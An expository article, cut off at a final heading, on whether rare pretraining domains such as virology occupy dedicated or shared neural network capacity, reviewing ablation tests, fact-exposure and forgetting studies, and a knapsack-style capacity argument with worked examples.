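# Whether rare pretraining domains get their own network capacity or share it

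## What it means for a rare domain to have its own capacity

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of words, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, comes before any tuning for conversation. Many subjects are *rare domains*, meaning they make up only a small fraction of the corpus. Examples include virology, nuclear physics and the less popular programming languages.

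Where a network stores a rare domain matters most when the domain is dangerous. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons, so a developer may want to give some users access to the model's knowledge of virology and withhold it from others. If the network holds virology in neurons that do nothing else, the developer can switch those neurons off and lose little besides virology. If the same neurons also handle ordinary biology or English, switching them off damages those as well.

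### How small the shares are

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the 3.90 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the next version, gives the same breakdown for 5.93 trillion tokens.

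| Source of text | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95.1% | 76.1% |
| Code | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Academic papers | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Science preprints | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mathematical proofs in code | 0.3% | not listed |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.09% | 0.04% |

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call the small curated sources "knowledge-dense" data in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. By their count, these sources supply less than 5% of OLMo 2's tokens, and Wikipedia alone supplies less than 0.1%. A dataset's *mixing ratio* is its share of the training tokens. Developers choose this ratio, and it can change quickly. For example, the share of academic papers rose ninefold between the two OLMo versions after the developers converted a large new collection of PDF files to text.

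The table sorts text by source, and a domain can appear in any row. Measuring how much hazardous biology the web pages contain therefore requires sorting them by content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for 409.9 million documents, about 500 billion tokens, from DCLM, the web collection that also supplies OLMo 2's web pages. They looked for text similar to the questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge of bioweapons. Their blocklist of 6,178 technical terms flagged the 8.42% of documents with two or more matches. A trained classifier then scored the flagged documents, and those scoring above one half made up 0.94% of the total.

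Neither figure is the true share. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in labelled test sets, but about half of what it flagged there was harmless. The figures also count documents, and a scientific paper is longer than most web pages, so the share of tokens may well be higher. The share also depends on the stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues added extra academic text for the last 50 billion tokens, and the same strict setting flagged 2.02% in that stage.

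A domain can be rare as a share of the corpus and still supply a lot of text, since even 0.94% is about 3.9 million documents.

### Tokens, neurons and updates

The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 is a fairly typical *transformer*, the standard design for language models. (A parameter, or weight, is one of the network's adjustable numbers.) The model first splits the text into tokens. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rare knowledge, notes that a common English word is usually a single token, while a rare name breaks into several. The network turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers rework the list in turn.

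Each layer contains two components. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one token's list at a time. It computes 11,008 intermediate values using a nonlinear function, then converts them back into 4,096 numbers. Each intermediate value is a *neuron*, so the model has 352,256 neurons across all layers. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the list they received, so later layers work on the sum of what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

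The *training loss* measures how far off those probabilities were. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if *p* was 1, and about 1.4 if *p* was one quarter. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, so a domain counts in proportion to its share of the tokens. If the loss on a domain with 0.1% of the tokens falls by 1, the average falls by only 0.001.

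A *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A *gradient update* moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. OLMo 2 makes one update per batch of about 4.2 million tokens. At Wikipedia's mixing ratio, an average batch holds about 4,000 Wikipedia tokens, or six or seven articles, and their gradients are added to those from the rest of the batch. According to Badhe and colleagues, the expected update from a rare fact is proportional to its frequency, and updates from common text can overwrite it between exposures.

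This procedure does not reserve neurons for any subject. Virology may end up with its own neurons as a by-product of lowering the average loss, but finding out whether it does requires measurement.

### A test for dedicated capacity

Researchers usually test whether a domain has its own capacity by *ablation*, which means setting the values of some neurons to zero and measuring how the loss changes on different kinds of text. A domain has *dedicated capacity* in a set of neurons if ablating them raises the loss on that domain to about the level of a model that never trained on it (necessity) and leaves the loss on all other text about the same (specificity). Neurons are *shared capacity* if several domains depend on them, so that ablating them raises the loss on all of those domains. The same definitions apply to individual weights and to directions in a layer's activation space.

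Either condition is trivial alone. Deleting the whole network gets rid of virology, and deleting nothing leaves everything else intact.

Suppose a researcher searches a model for virology neurons and finds two candidate sets of 400 neurons each. A similar model trained without any virology has a loss of 2.60 on virology papers. These numbers are invented.

| Loss on | Virology papers | General biology | Other web text |
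|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Set A ablated | 2.60 | 2.70 | 3.10 |
| Set B ablated | 2.60 | 2.12 | 2.51 |

The two sets look identical on virology papers alone. Ablating either one raises the loss by 0.60, which means the model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, 55% of the probability it gave before. But ablating set A raises the loss by 0.60 on all other text too. Perhaps set A contains neurons that track which noun a verb belongs to, which the model needs as much for recipes as for virology papers. Both sets are necessary for virology, but only set B is specific to it, so only set B would be useful to someone who wants to remove virology from the model.

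The column for general biology matters because we would expect specificity to fail in closely related domains. Removing a set of neurons could leave a model's performance on sports reports intact but destroy its performance on cell biology, and an average over web text would barely show the loss. O'Brien and colleagues therefore score high-school and college biology separately from 53 subjects outside biology.

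Published studies measure the same two things under other names. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) calls the change in loss after ablation "sequence forgetting" on a memorized text and "model degradation" on held-out text. Roland and colleagues use separate scores for general text, the rare domains that the model should retain, and the rare domains it should lose.

Necessity is harder to establish than the invented table makes it look. A model can score well on a test without having the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer choices from WMDP-Bio without the questions, and all three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 items. A score above chance after an ablation may therefore reflect guessable questions. A low score can also mislead, because an ablation can block access to knowledge that the network still holds elsewhere. Roland and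 colleagues check for this by training the altered model on about half a million tokens from the lost domain and then measuring again. Any model learns something from that much text, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the domain, which they treat as the gold standard for removal.

### Rare tokens, passages, facts and domains

Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of rare knowledge in the literature. Researchers count tokens, entities or documents, and the survey treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to be rare. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what is rare. A token is rare if it seldom occurs in the corpus. A passage is rare if the corpus holds few copies of its exact wording, and a fact is rare if few texts state it in any wording. A domain is rare if its texts together make up a small share of the tokens.

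These often differ. For example, the name of an obscure virus may break into common tokens, and a licence notice repeated on a million websites contains hardly any facts. The developers of Olmo 3 removed exact copies from their web collection, which cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. This reduces the number of copies of a passage, but a fact worded differently on a hundred pages still occurs a hundred times.

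The *exposure count* of a fact or passage is the number of times it appears during training. For facts, the count normally includes every wording. The mixing ratio alone does not determine the exposure count. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each time a biography came up, a program shuffled its sentences and chose a new template for each one. With a mixing ratio of 10% and 32 billion training tokens, each person came up about 100 times. If the biographies had covered a hundred times as many people at the same mixing ratio, each person would have come up about once.

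### Low frequency and atypical text

How often a text occurs is also separate from how much it resembles other text. *Atypical text* is unlike the rest of the corpus, however often it occurs.

A random string of tokens that is repeated 128 times in training appears more often than most passages, but it is atypical. Grammar and general knowledge don't help predict its next token, so the network has to store the string more or less whole. A biography may appear only once, yet nearly everything in it is typical. Thousands of other sentences state where someone was born, so only the link between this name and this city is new.

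A virology paper belongs to a rare domain, but it is written in ordinary scientific English, with the same verbs, statistics and citation habits as a paper on crop yields, and other papers may repeat its main findings. Even its technical vocabulary is less distinctive than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and its many false alarms suggest that hazardous and harmless biology have much in common as text.

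To separate frequency from typicality, Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on about 16 million tokens of children's stories. In one version, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, they attached random token strings to 100 stories and repeated those 128 times. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text and ablated them. Removing the natural stories did more damage to the rest of the model than removing the random strings. One of the methods removed the strings readily but mostly failed to remove the stories.

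The repetition count was the same in both versions, so frequency can't explain the difference. The models were tiny and the stories simple, so the numbers can't safely be applied to a large model trained on the web. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about evidence from random strings, which earlier studies of memorization commonly used. A network may give such strings their own neurons because they resemble nothing else, whereas a virology paper has much in common with other text.

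### Partly dedicated, partly shared, or never stored

A domain can have some capacity of its own and share the rest. The network might handle the grammar of virology papers with neurons that serve all English text and store the names of viral proteins in a few neurons used only for virology. Roland and colleagues deliberately built a network roughly like this. Each of four rare domains gets small additional MLPs, while all domains share attention and the main MLPs. When they switch off a domain's additional MLPs, loss rises mostly on a sparse set of tokens specific to that domain. This shows that such a division is possible, though not that ordinary training produces it. They also suspect that in small models most of the improvement on any domain comes from general language structure, and that the domain-specific part grows with the size of the model and its corpus. If so, how much dedicated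 capacity a domain appears to have will depend partly on the size of the model tested.

The remaining possibility is that the network never stored the domain. Gu and colleagues found mixing ratios below which their models recalled almost none of the biographies, even after hundreds of exposures to each. Ablation alone can miss this. If no set of neurons that a researcher ablates hurts performance on virology more than on other text, virology may be spread across the whole network, the network may hold several copies of it, or the network may never have stored it. A researcher can check whether the network stored virology by testing it, before ablating anything, for facts that it could have learned only from virology texts.

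## How often a fact must be seen before a model can recall it

A fact can't have dedicated neurons in a network that never stored it. The number of exposures needed to store a fact depends on how far apart they are, how large the network is, what else it trains on, and how precise its arithmetic is.

### One fact during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on their original data. Every 100 updates, they replaced part of the batch with short passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, that could not have appeared in the earlier training data. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, some ten times with new wording each time, and some only once. To follow how the models learned each fact,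 the researchers tracked the log probability of the key phrase in a test sentence from one update to the next.

This log probability jumped right after each exposure and fell again while the model trained on other text. As an invented example, suppose the right name starts with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises it to 2%, later updates lower it to 1.3%, and the next exposure raises it from there. The model recalls the fact once the right name is more probable than any alternative.

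The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. Longer pretraining therefore seems to help by giving the model more exposures to a fact, not by making it learn more from each one. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two were roughly level about 1,100 updates after the last exposure.

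### The learnability threshold

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left *t* updates after its peak:

*R*(*t*) = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

*R* is 1 at the peak and 0 when nothing remains. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *t*:

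*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the decay constant *a* was mostly between 0.2 and 0.25 when the test sentence repeated or reworded a sentence from the passage. At 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the peak gain between updates 10 and 100, and another quarter between updates 100 and 1,000. (The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the gain would vanish within about 150 updates, whereas the models still held some of it after 1,100.)

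If the line continues downward, it eventually reaches zero. From this, Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold*, the longest gap between exposures that still lets the gains add up. If the gaps between a fact's appearances are longer than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact. Training longer on the same mixture would not help, because it would add exposures without shortening the gaps.

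The idea is plausible, but the experiment doesn't determine the threshold precisely. The researchers followed the models for about 1,100 updates after the last exposure and extrapolated from there, so a small change in slope greatly changes the estimate. If the line equals 1 at one update after the peak, *a* = 0.25 puts the threshold at 10,000 updates and *a* = 0.20 puts it at 100,000. At OLMo's batch size, in a run of 3.9 trillion tokens, the first threshold would require about 90 evenly spaced exposures and the second about nine. If the curve flattens before it reaches zero, there is no threshold. Chang and colleagues warn that the true value probably varies with the type of fact, for instance with how many related facts the corpus contains.

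The threshold also depends on training settings. When the researchers cut the batch size to one sixteenth, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain faded so much faster that the estimated threshold, counted in tokens, became dozens of times smaller. A lower learning rate (the size of each update step) slowed forgetting.

### Later tests

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, studied real facts instead of invented ones. They labelled every mention of a person, place or thing that they could identify in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The labels let them count exposures to a fact as the number of text chunks that mention both a question's subject and its answer. They tested the largest model every 20,000 updates and recorded which facts it had gained and lost since the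 previous test.

The model did better on frequent facts overall, but the results did not fit a simple threshold. Over the run, it forgot a total of 5.2% of facts seen more than 1,000 times between two tests, yet it learned 8% of facts seen one to ten times between tests. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns or forgets.

The 8% is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold, since ten exposures in 20,000 updates are 2,000 updates apart on average, and a single exposure has no others to build on. However, a model can sometimes guess a real person's country or religion from the name, which it can't do for an invented government. The model may also have seen some of these facts before the interval began. Some of the forgetting among frequent facts may occur because a model can only forget what it has learned.

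Exposures also differ in how much they help recall. For frequent facts, the questions the model answered correctly had a somewhat larger share of chunks that named both the subject and the answer, rather than referring to either by a pronoun or description. Timing also seems to matter. The model learned most in the last 20,000 updates, when the learning rate was lowest. Gottesman and colleagues take this as a sign that learning does not follow the learning-rate schedule, but it would also fit Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget more slowly at low learning rates.

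In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people and varied how often each person appeared, from 1 to 256 times. When a model of about 40 million parameters trained on biographies alone, recall seems to have risen most steeply at two to four exposures. When the biographies made up 7.2% of a mixture with web text, the model rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

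The required count rose roughly tenfold or more, but the second run was also about 15 times as long. Recall rose when a fact appeared once every 500 to 1,000 updates in the first run and once every 300 to 3,000 in the second. We would expect similar gaps if spacing matters more than the total count. This evidence is only suggestive, because the web text also competed with the biographies for capacity, and Lu and Zhang did not set out to separate the two effects.

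Overall, the later work supports the view that gains in recall build up with repeated exposure to a fact and fade between exposures. It gives less support to the idea that a single fixed threshold can predict which facts a model will miss.

### Recall, model size and topic frequency

The training data of most large models is secret, so studies of these models use proxies for how often a fact appeared in it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right title, authors, year and venue, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. They estimated how common a topic is in the training data from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue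 of scholarly literature. Their study builds on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity.

For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

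Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters. Climate change has 1,222,665 works in the catalogue, so the sum in brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and the predicted quality is 0.58. School dropout prevention in rural areas has 32 works. The sum is then 2.73 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −1.77, and the predicted quality is 0.15. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

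| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row goes beyond the fitted range, but we can compare it with a real model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, and Smith and colleagues found that such models fall below the curve for their total size.

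A larger model can do as well on a rare topic as a smaller model does on a common one. Climate change has 38,000 times as many works as rural dropout prevention, but according to the equation, a model would need only about 27 times as many parameters to do as well on the rarer topic. Within a topic, larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405B version.

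The fit explains 60% of the variance, so individual predictions can be far off. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, though both have the same number of parameters. The catalogue count is also an ambiguous measure of exposure, because a topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more text about each. Since the models could list any ten papers on a topic, the scores probably reflect the best-known ones. The equation is a useful summary of how recall varies, but it doesn't show how many exposures a particular fact needs.

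*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses recall of obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The test has 1,400 questions, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity, about facts such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variance. When Li predicted each model's size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval is about a factor of three in either direction.

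Part of this close fit comes from how Li built the test. He sorted questions into tiers by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model answered but a larger one missed. The relation doesn't depend entirely on that selection, since model size also explained 90% of the variance on SimpleQA, a separate test of factual recall, though for only ten models.

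Li also found that newer models recalled barely more of the obscure facts than older models of the same size, even as scores on reasoning tests rose quickly. This suggests that better training methods have hardly reduced the number of parameters that obscure facts require.

However, the benefit of size depends on how often a fact appears in training. In Gottesman and colleagues' models, increasing size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 exposures and made little difference below that. This is roughly what an S-shaped curve would look like at its low end, where it is nearly flat.

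Even well-known things have facts that rarely appear in text. For entities with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge without mentioning when it opened. By the same reasoning, a model could know the common facts about a virus but not a laboratory detail that appears in only three papers.

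### Why average loss hides rare facts

Lu and Zhang designed their biographies to test whether lower-precision arithmetic affects the learning of rare facts. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers. Newer hardware can multiply 4-bit numbers, which saves time and memory but requires much coarser rounding. Developers judge such methods largely by loss on held-out text, and 4-bit training does well by that measure.

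Lu and Zhang trained the same models in a 16-bit format and in simulated NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, and compared how many exposures each version needed to reach the same recall.

| Training data | Increase in loss with 4 bits | Exposures needed, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 0.5% | 1.32 times |
| Biographies in web text | 2% | 1.52 times |

Some of the difference came from rounding during the test. When both models ran in 16-bit arithmetic at test time, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30, so most of the deficit in the first case and somewhat more than half in the second arose during training.

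Noise in the gradient appears to be part of the cause. Adding random noise with an average of zero to the gradients of a 16-bit model slowed learning about as much as rounding those gradients did, and neither changed the loss much. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, divides each step by the typical size of the gradient. Noise increases that size, so the steps shrink, and it also adds random movement that obscures part of the signal. Repetition can make up for this when a fact is common, but much less so when the model sees the fact only four times.

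The loss barely registers the damage because facts, like domains, count in proportion to their frequency. If *f*(*n*) is the fraction of facts with *n* exposures and Δ(*n*) is the increase in loss on those facts, the average increase is

Σ *f*(*n*) · *n* · Δ(*n*) / Σ *f*(*n*) · *n*

Lu and Zhang divided the invented people equally among nine exposure counts: 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. People who appeared once made up a ninth of the people but only 1 in 511 of the biographies. Those who appeared 256 times supplied half the biographies, and both models had learned the facts about them. Training in 4-bit raised the loss on the tokens that state a fact by 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times, and by at most 0.07 for facts seen 32 or more times. The average increase is 0.32 if each fact counts once, but only 0.04 if facts are weighted by frequency, as they are in a normal loss. Including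 the template words in each biography dilutes the difference further.

A validation set can also leave out the rare material. In the web text experiment, the held-out text contained none of the biographies, so validation loss could reflect the model's poorer recall of them only indirectly.

These models had fewer than 100 million parameters and trained on at most 1 billion tokens, so the penalty may be much larger or smaller in a production model. But averaging hides the penalty at any scale, and it hides the loss of rare facts after an ablation in the same way.

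### Stored, but where?

A network can store more facts than it recalls when tested. With the same weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percentage points higher on Li's questions when it could reason before answering. Li's size estimates for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and he attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller model.

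Even perfect recall doesn't show which weights hold a fact. Smith and colleagues motivate their equation with a theory in which facts overlap in the network and interfere with each other, but they note that their data do not rule out other explanations. Recall could also rise with model size and fact frequency in a network that gave each fact its own neurons and left out the rarest facts when it ran out of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicts recall better than the number active for each token. This suggests that facts are spread across many experts, but it doesn't show whether a rare fact shares its expert's neurons with common ones.

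## How limited capacity is divided between a rare domain and ordinary web text

A network can store only a limited amount of information, and any capacity that goes to a rare domain could have lowered the loss on common text instead. This competition may explain why a model can fail to learn a rare domain even when it has more than enough capacity to store it.

### How many bits a parameter holds

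Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity in *Physics of Language Models* by training small transformers only on biographies of invented people and calculating how much information the models had stored. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking a birth city from 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6. Each person's birth city, birth date, gender, university, subject and employer total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

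After 1,000 exposures to each person, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored at most about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The figure depends on the method, and Li cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues (2025).

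Models without MLPs stored as much as models with them after 1,000 exposures, but less than two thirds as much after 100, so this capacity doesn't sit only in MLP neurons. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could erase far more than that layer's proportional share of the knowledge. They mention this result only briefly, but it suggests that layers store facts jointly, which would make it harder to remove one set of facts by ablation.

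### The knapsack argument

These models were trained only on biographies. Gu and colleagues analyse what happens when web text takes up the same capacity by treating a fully trained model as the best possible learner with *M* bits of capacity. Dividing the capacity is then a *fractional knapsack problem*, which is about filling a bag that has a weight limit with goods that can be cut into pieces. The best strategy is to pack the goods worth most per kilogram first, then the next most valuable, until the bag is full. Here the weight limit is *M*, and the value of a bit is how much it lowers the average training loss.

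Suppose the rare domain has a mixing ratio of *r* and consists of *N* equally common facts. For now, suppose also that each fact takes a single token to state. A given fact then accounts for *r*/*N* of all the tokens the model must predict. If we measure loss in bits, storing one more bit about the fact lowers the loss by 1 each time the fact comes up, so the average loss falls by

*r*/*N*

The benefit is the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts.

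Web text is different because each additional bit helps less than the last. Loss on web text falls roughly as a power law in capacity:

*L*(*M*) = *C* + *A*/*M*^*α*

*C* is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The slope of this curve shows that one more bit lowers the loss on web text by *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1). Web text makes up 1 − *r* of the tokens, so the average loss falls by

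(1 − *r*) · *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1)

If all the capacity is on web text, moving one bit to the facts lowers the average loss only if *r*/*N* is the larger of the two values. The threshold is where they are equal:

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *N* · *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1)

When *r* is small, the left side is almost equal to *r*, so the critical mixing ratio is proportional to *N*/*M*^(*α*+1). The ratio rises in proportion to the number of facts, and doubling the model size cuts it by more than half.

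In ordinary prose, a fact takes more than one token to state. If it takes *s* tokens, each fact comes up *s* times less often at the same mixing ratio, so *N* in the formula becomes *N* · *s*, the length of the dataset in tokens if each fact appears once.

This agrees with a theorem that Gu and colleagues prove. They write *p* for the frequency of each fact within the rare domain, which is 1/(*N* · *s*) here. According to the theorem, the best learner stores none of the facts as long as the slope of the web curve at *M* is steeper than *p* · *r*/(1 − *r*), which is the same condition. They also prove that if the facts contain *H* bits in total, the learner has stored all of them once capacity exceeds this first threshold by *H*. Between these two thresholds, every added bit of capacity goes to the facts, so the loss on web text stops improving.

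### A worked case

Suppose a model has 50 million parameters and a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, so *M* is 100 million bits. The rare domain has 1 million facts of 10 bits each, and each fact takes 20 tokens to state. For web text, *α* is 0.283, and the part of the loss that depends on capacity, *A*/*M*^*α*, is 1 bit per token. All these numbers except *α* are invented.

One more bit of capacity for web text lowers its loss by 0.283/100,000,000, or 2.83 billionths of a bit per token. One more bit for the facts lowers the average loss by *r*/20,000,000, where *r* is the mixing ratio. Weighting the web-text reduction by 1 − *r* and setting the two equal gives *r*/(1 − *r*) = 0.057, so the threshold is *r* = 5.4%.

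Storing every fact would take 10 million bits away from web text. With 90 million bits left for web text, the web curve is slightly steeper, and the same calculation gives 6.1%. The best learner therefore stores none of the facts at 5.4% and all of them at 6.1%, although they would fill only a tenth of its capacity. For a model ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.29%.

### What the experiments found

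Gu and colleagues tested the theory on openly published Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mixed their invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A model got a fact right if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. Guessing would be right 0.44% of the time.

The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for a 70-million-parameter model, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens. The exposure counts follow from the length of the dataset.

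| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

The model had enough capacity to store all the biographies. At 47.6 bits each, they come to about 15 million bits, and a model of this size can hold about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

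The rise is much more gradual than the theory predicts. By the same arithmetic as in the worked case, the model should go from storing nothing to storing everything as the mixing ratio rises by about three percentage points, but it still missed two in five facts at a ratio of 0.45. Incomplete training may explain part of this, since the theory describes a model that more training would not improve.

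Larger models also had a threshold. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing at a mixing ratio of 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. At a fixed mixing ratio, recall stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The transition also appeared at 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but these runs are weaker evidence for the theory. The largest model trained on 1 billion tokens, so it was far from fully trained.

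Gu and colleagues tested whether low recall was due to too few exposures by extending the 70-million-parameter model's training, at a ratio of 0.2, to 512 billion tokens. Recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. The larger model's recall also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures.

They also measured how many training steps the smaller model needed to recall 40% of the facts. If only total exposures mattered, halving the mixing ratio would double the number of steps. For ratios between 0.3 and 0.55, the fitted curve implies that halving the ratio requires about 14 times as many steps. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as that curve predicts.

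### Thresholds for facts of different frequency

The theory also predicts that a fact is worth storing only if its share of the training text reaches a threshold proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some of which appeared far more often than others. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, the researchers found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss curve on web text gave *α* = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1 + *α* = 1.283. The two exponents are fairly close, especially since *α* came from a separate measurement.

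They then tested published models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. They used the monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often a fact appeared in training, and estimated how popular a subject had to be for each model to answer 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, though the slope differed between families.

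The Wikipedia test supports the claim that larger models recall rarer facts, but it doesn't show that recall appears abruptly, because recall that improved smoothly could also cross 60%. For example, the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to recall of scholarly references has no threshold, but it also implies a power law between model size and the topic frequency needed for any given score.

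### Exposures per fact matter more than the domain's share

The formula depends on both the mixing ratio and the number of facts, so we can't predict from a domain's share alone whether a model will learn it. Gu and colleagues showed this by discarding some of the 1.28 million biographies and repeating the rest more often. The table shows their 410-million-parameter models after 32 billion tokens. The last column is the accuracy on the remaining biographies, calculated from the published accuracy over all 1.28 million.

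| Biographies kept | Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Recall of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.3 | 75 | under 1% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 80 | about 2% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 89 | about 71% |
| 640,000 | 0.2 | 100 | about 75% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 | 100 | about 80% |
| 320,000 | 0.2 | 200 | about 94% |

Two runs gave each biography about 100 exposures. Recall was similar in both, although biographies made up twice the share of the training text in one of them. Recall jumped between 80 and 89 exposures, a much sharper transition than in the smaller model.

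All these runs have the same length, so the number of exposures per fact measures how frequent each fact is relative to the rest of the data. This number is less informative when runs differ in length. At a ratio of 0.2 with all 1.28 million biographies, training four times as long raised exposures per fact from 50 to 200 but hardly changed recall. The longer run also contained four times as much web text, so the relative value of the two kinds of text stayed the same.

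A model can learn a much rarer task if every example teaches the same thing. Gu and colleagues added step-by-step solutions for finding the largest of 30 numbers, all repeating one short procedure, to a collection of mathematical web pages. The collection was half of the training text, but the solutions made up less than 0.01% of the total. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 examples. A model of the same size had learned almost nothing about 320,000 people whose biographies made up a fifth of its training text, where each biography introduced new facts.

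### Two ways to cross the threshold

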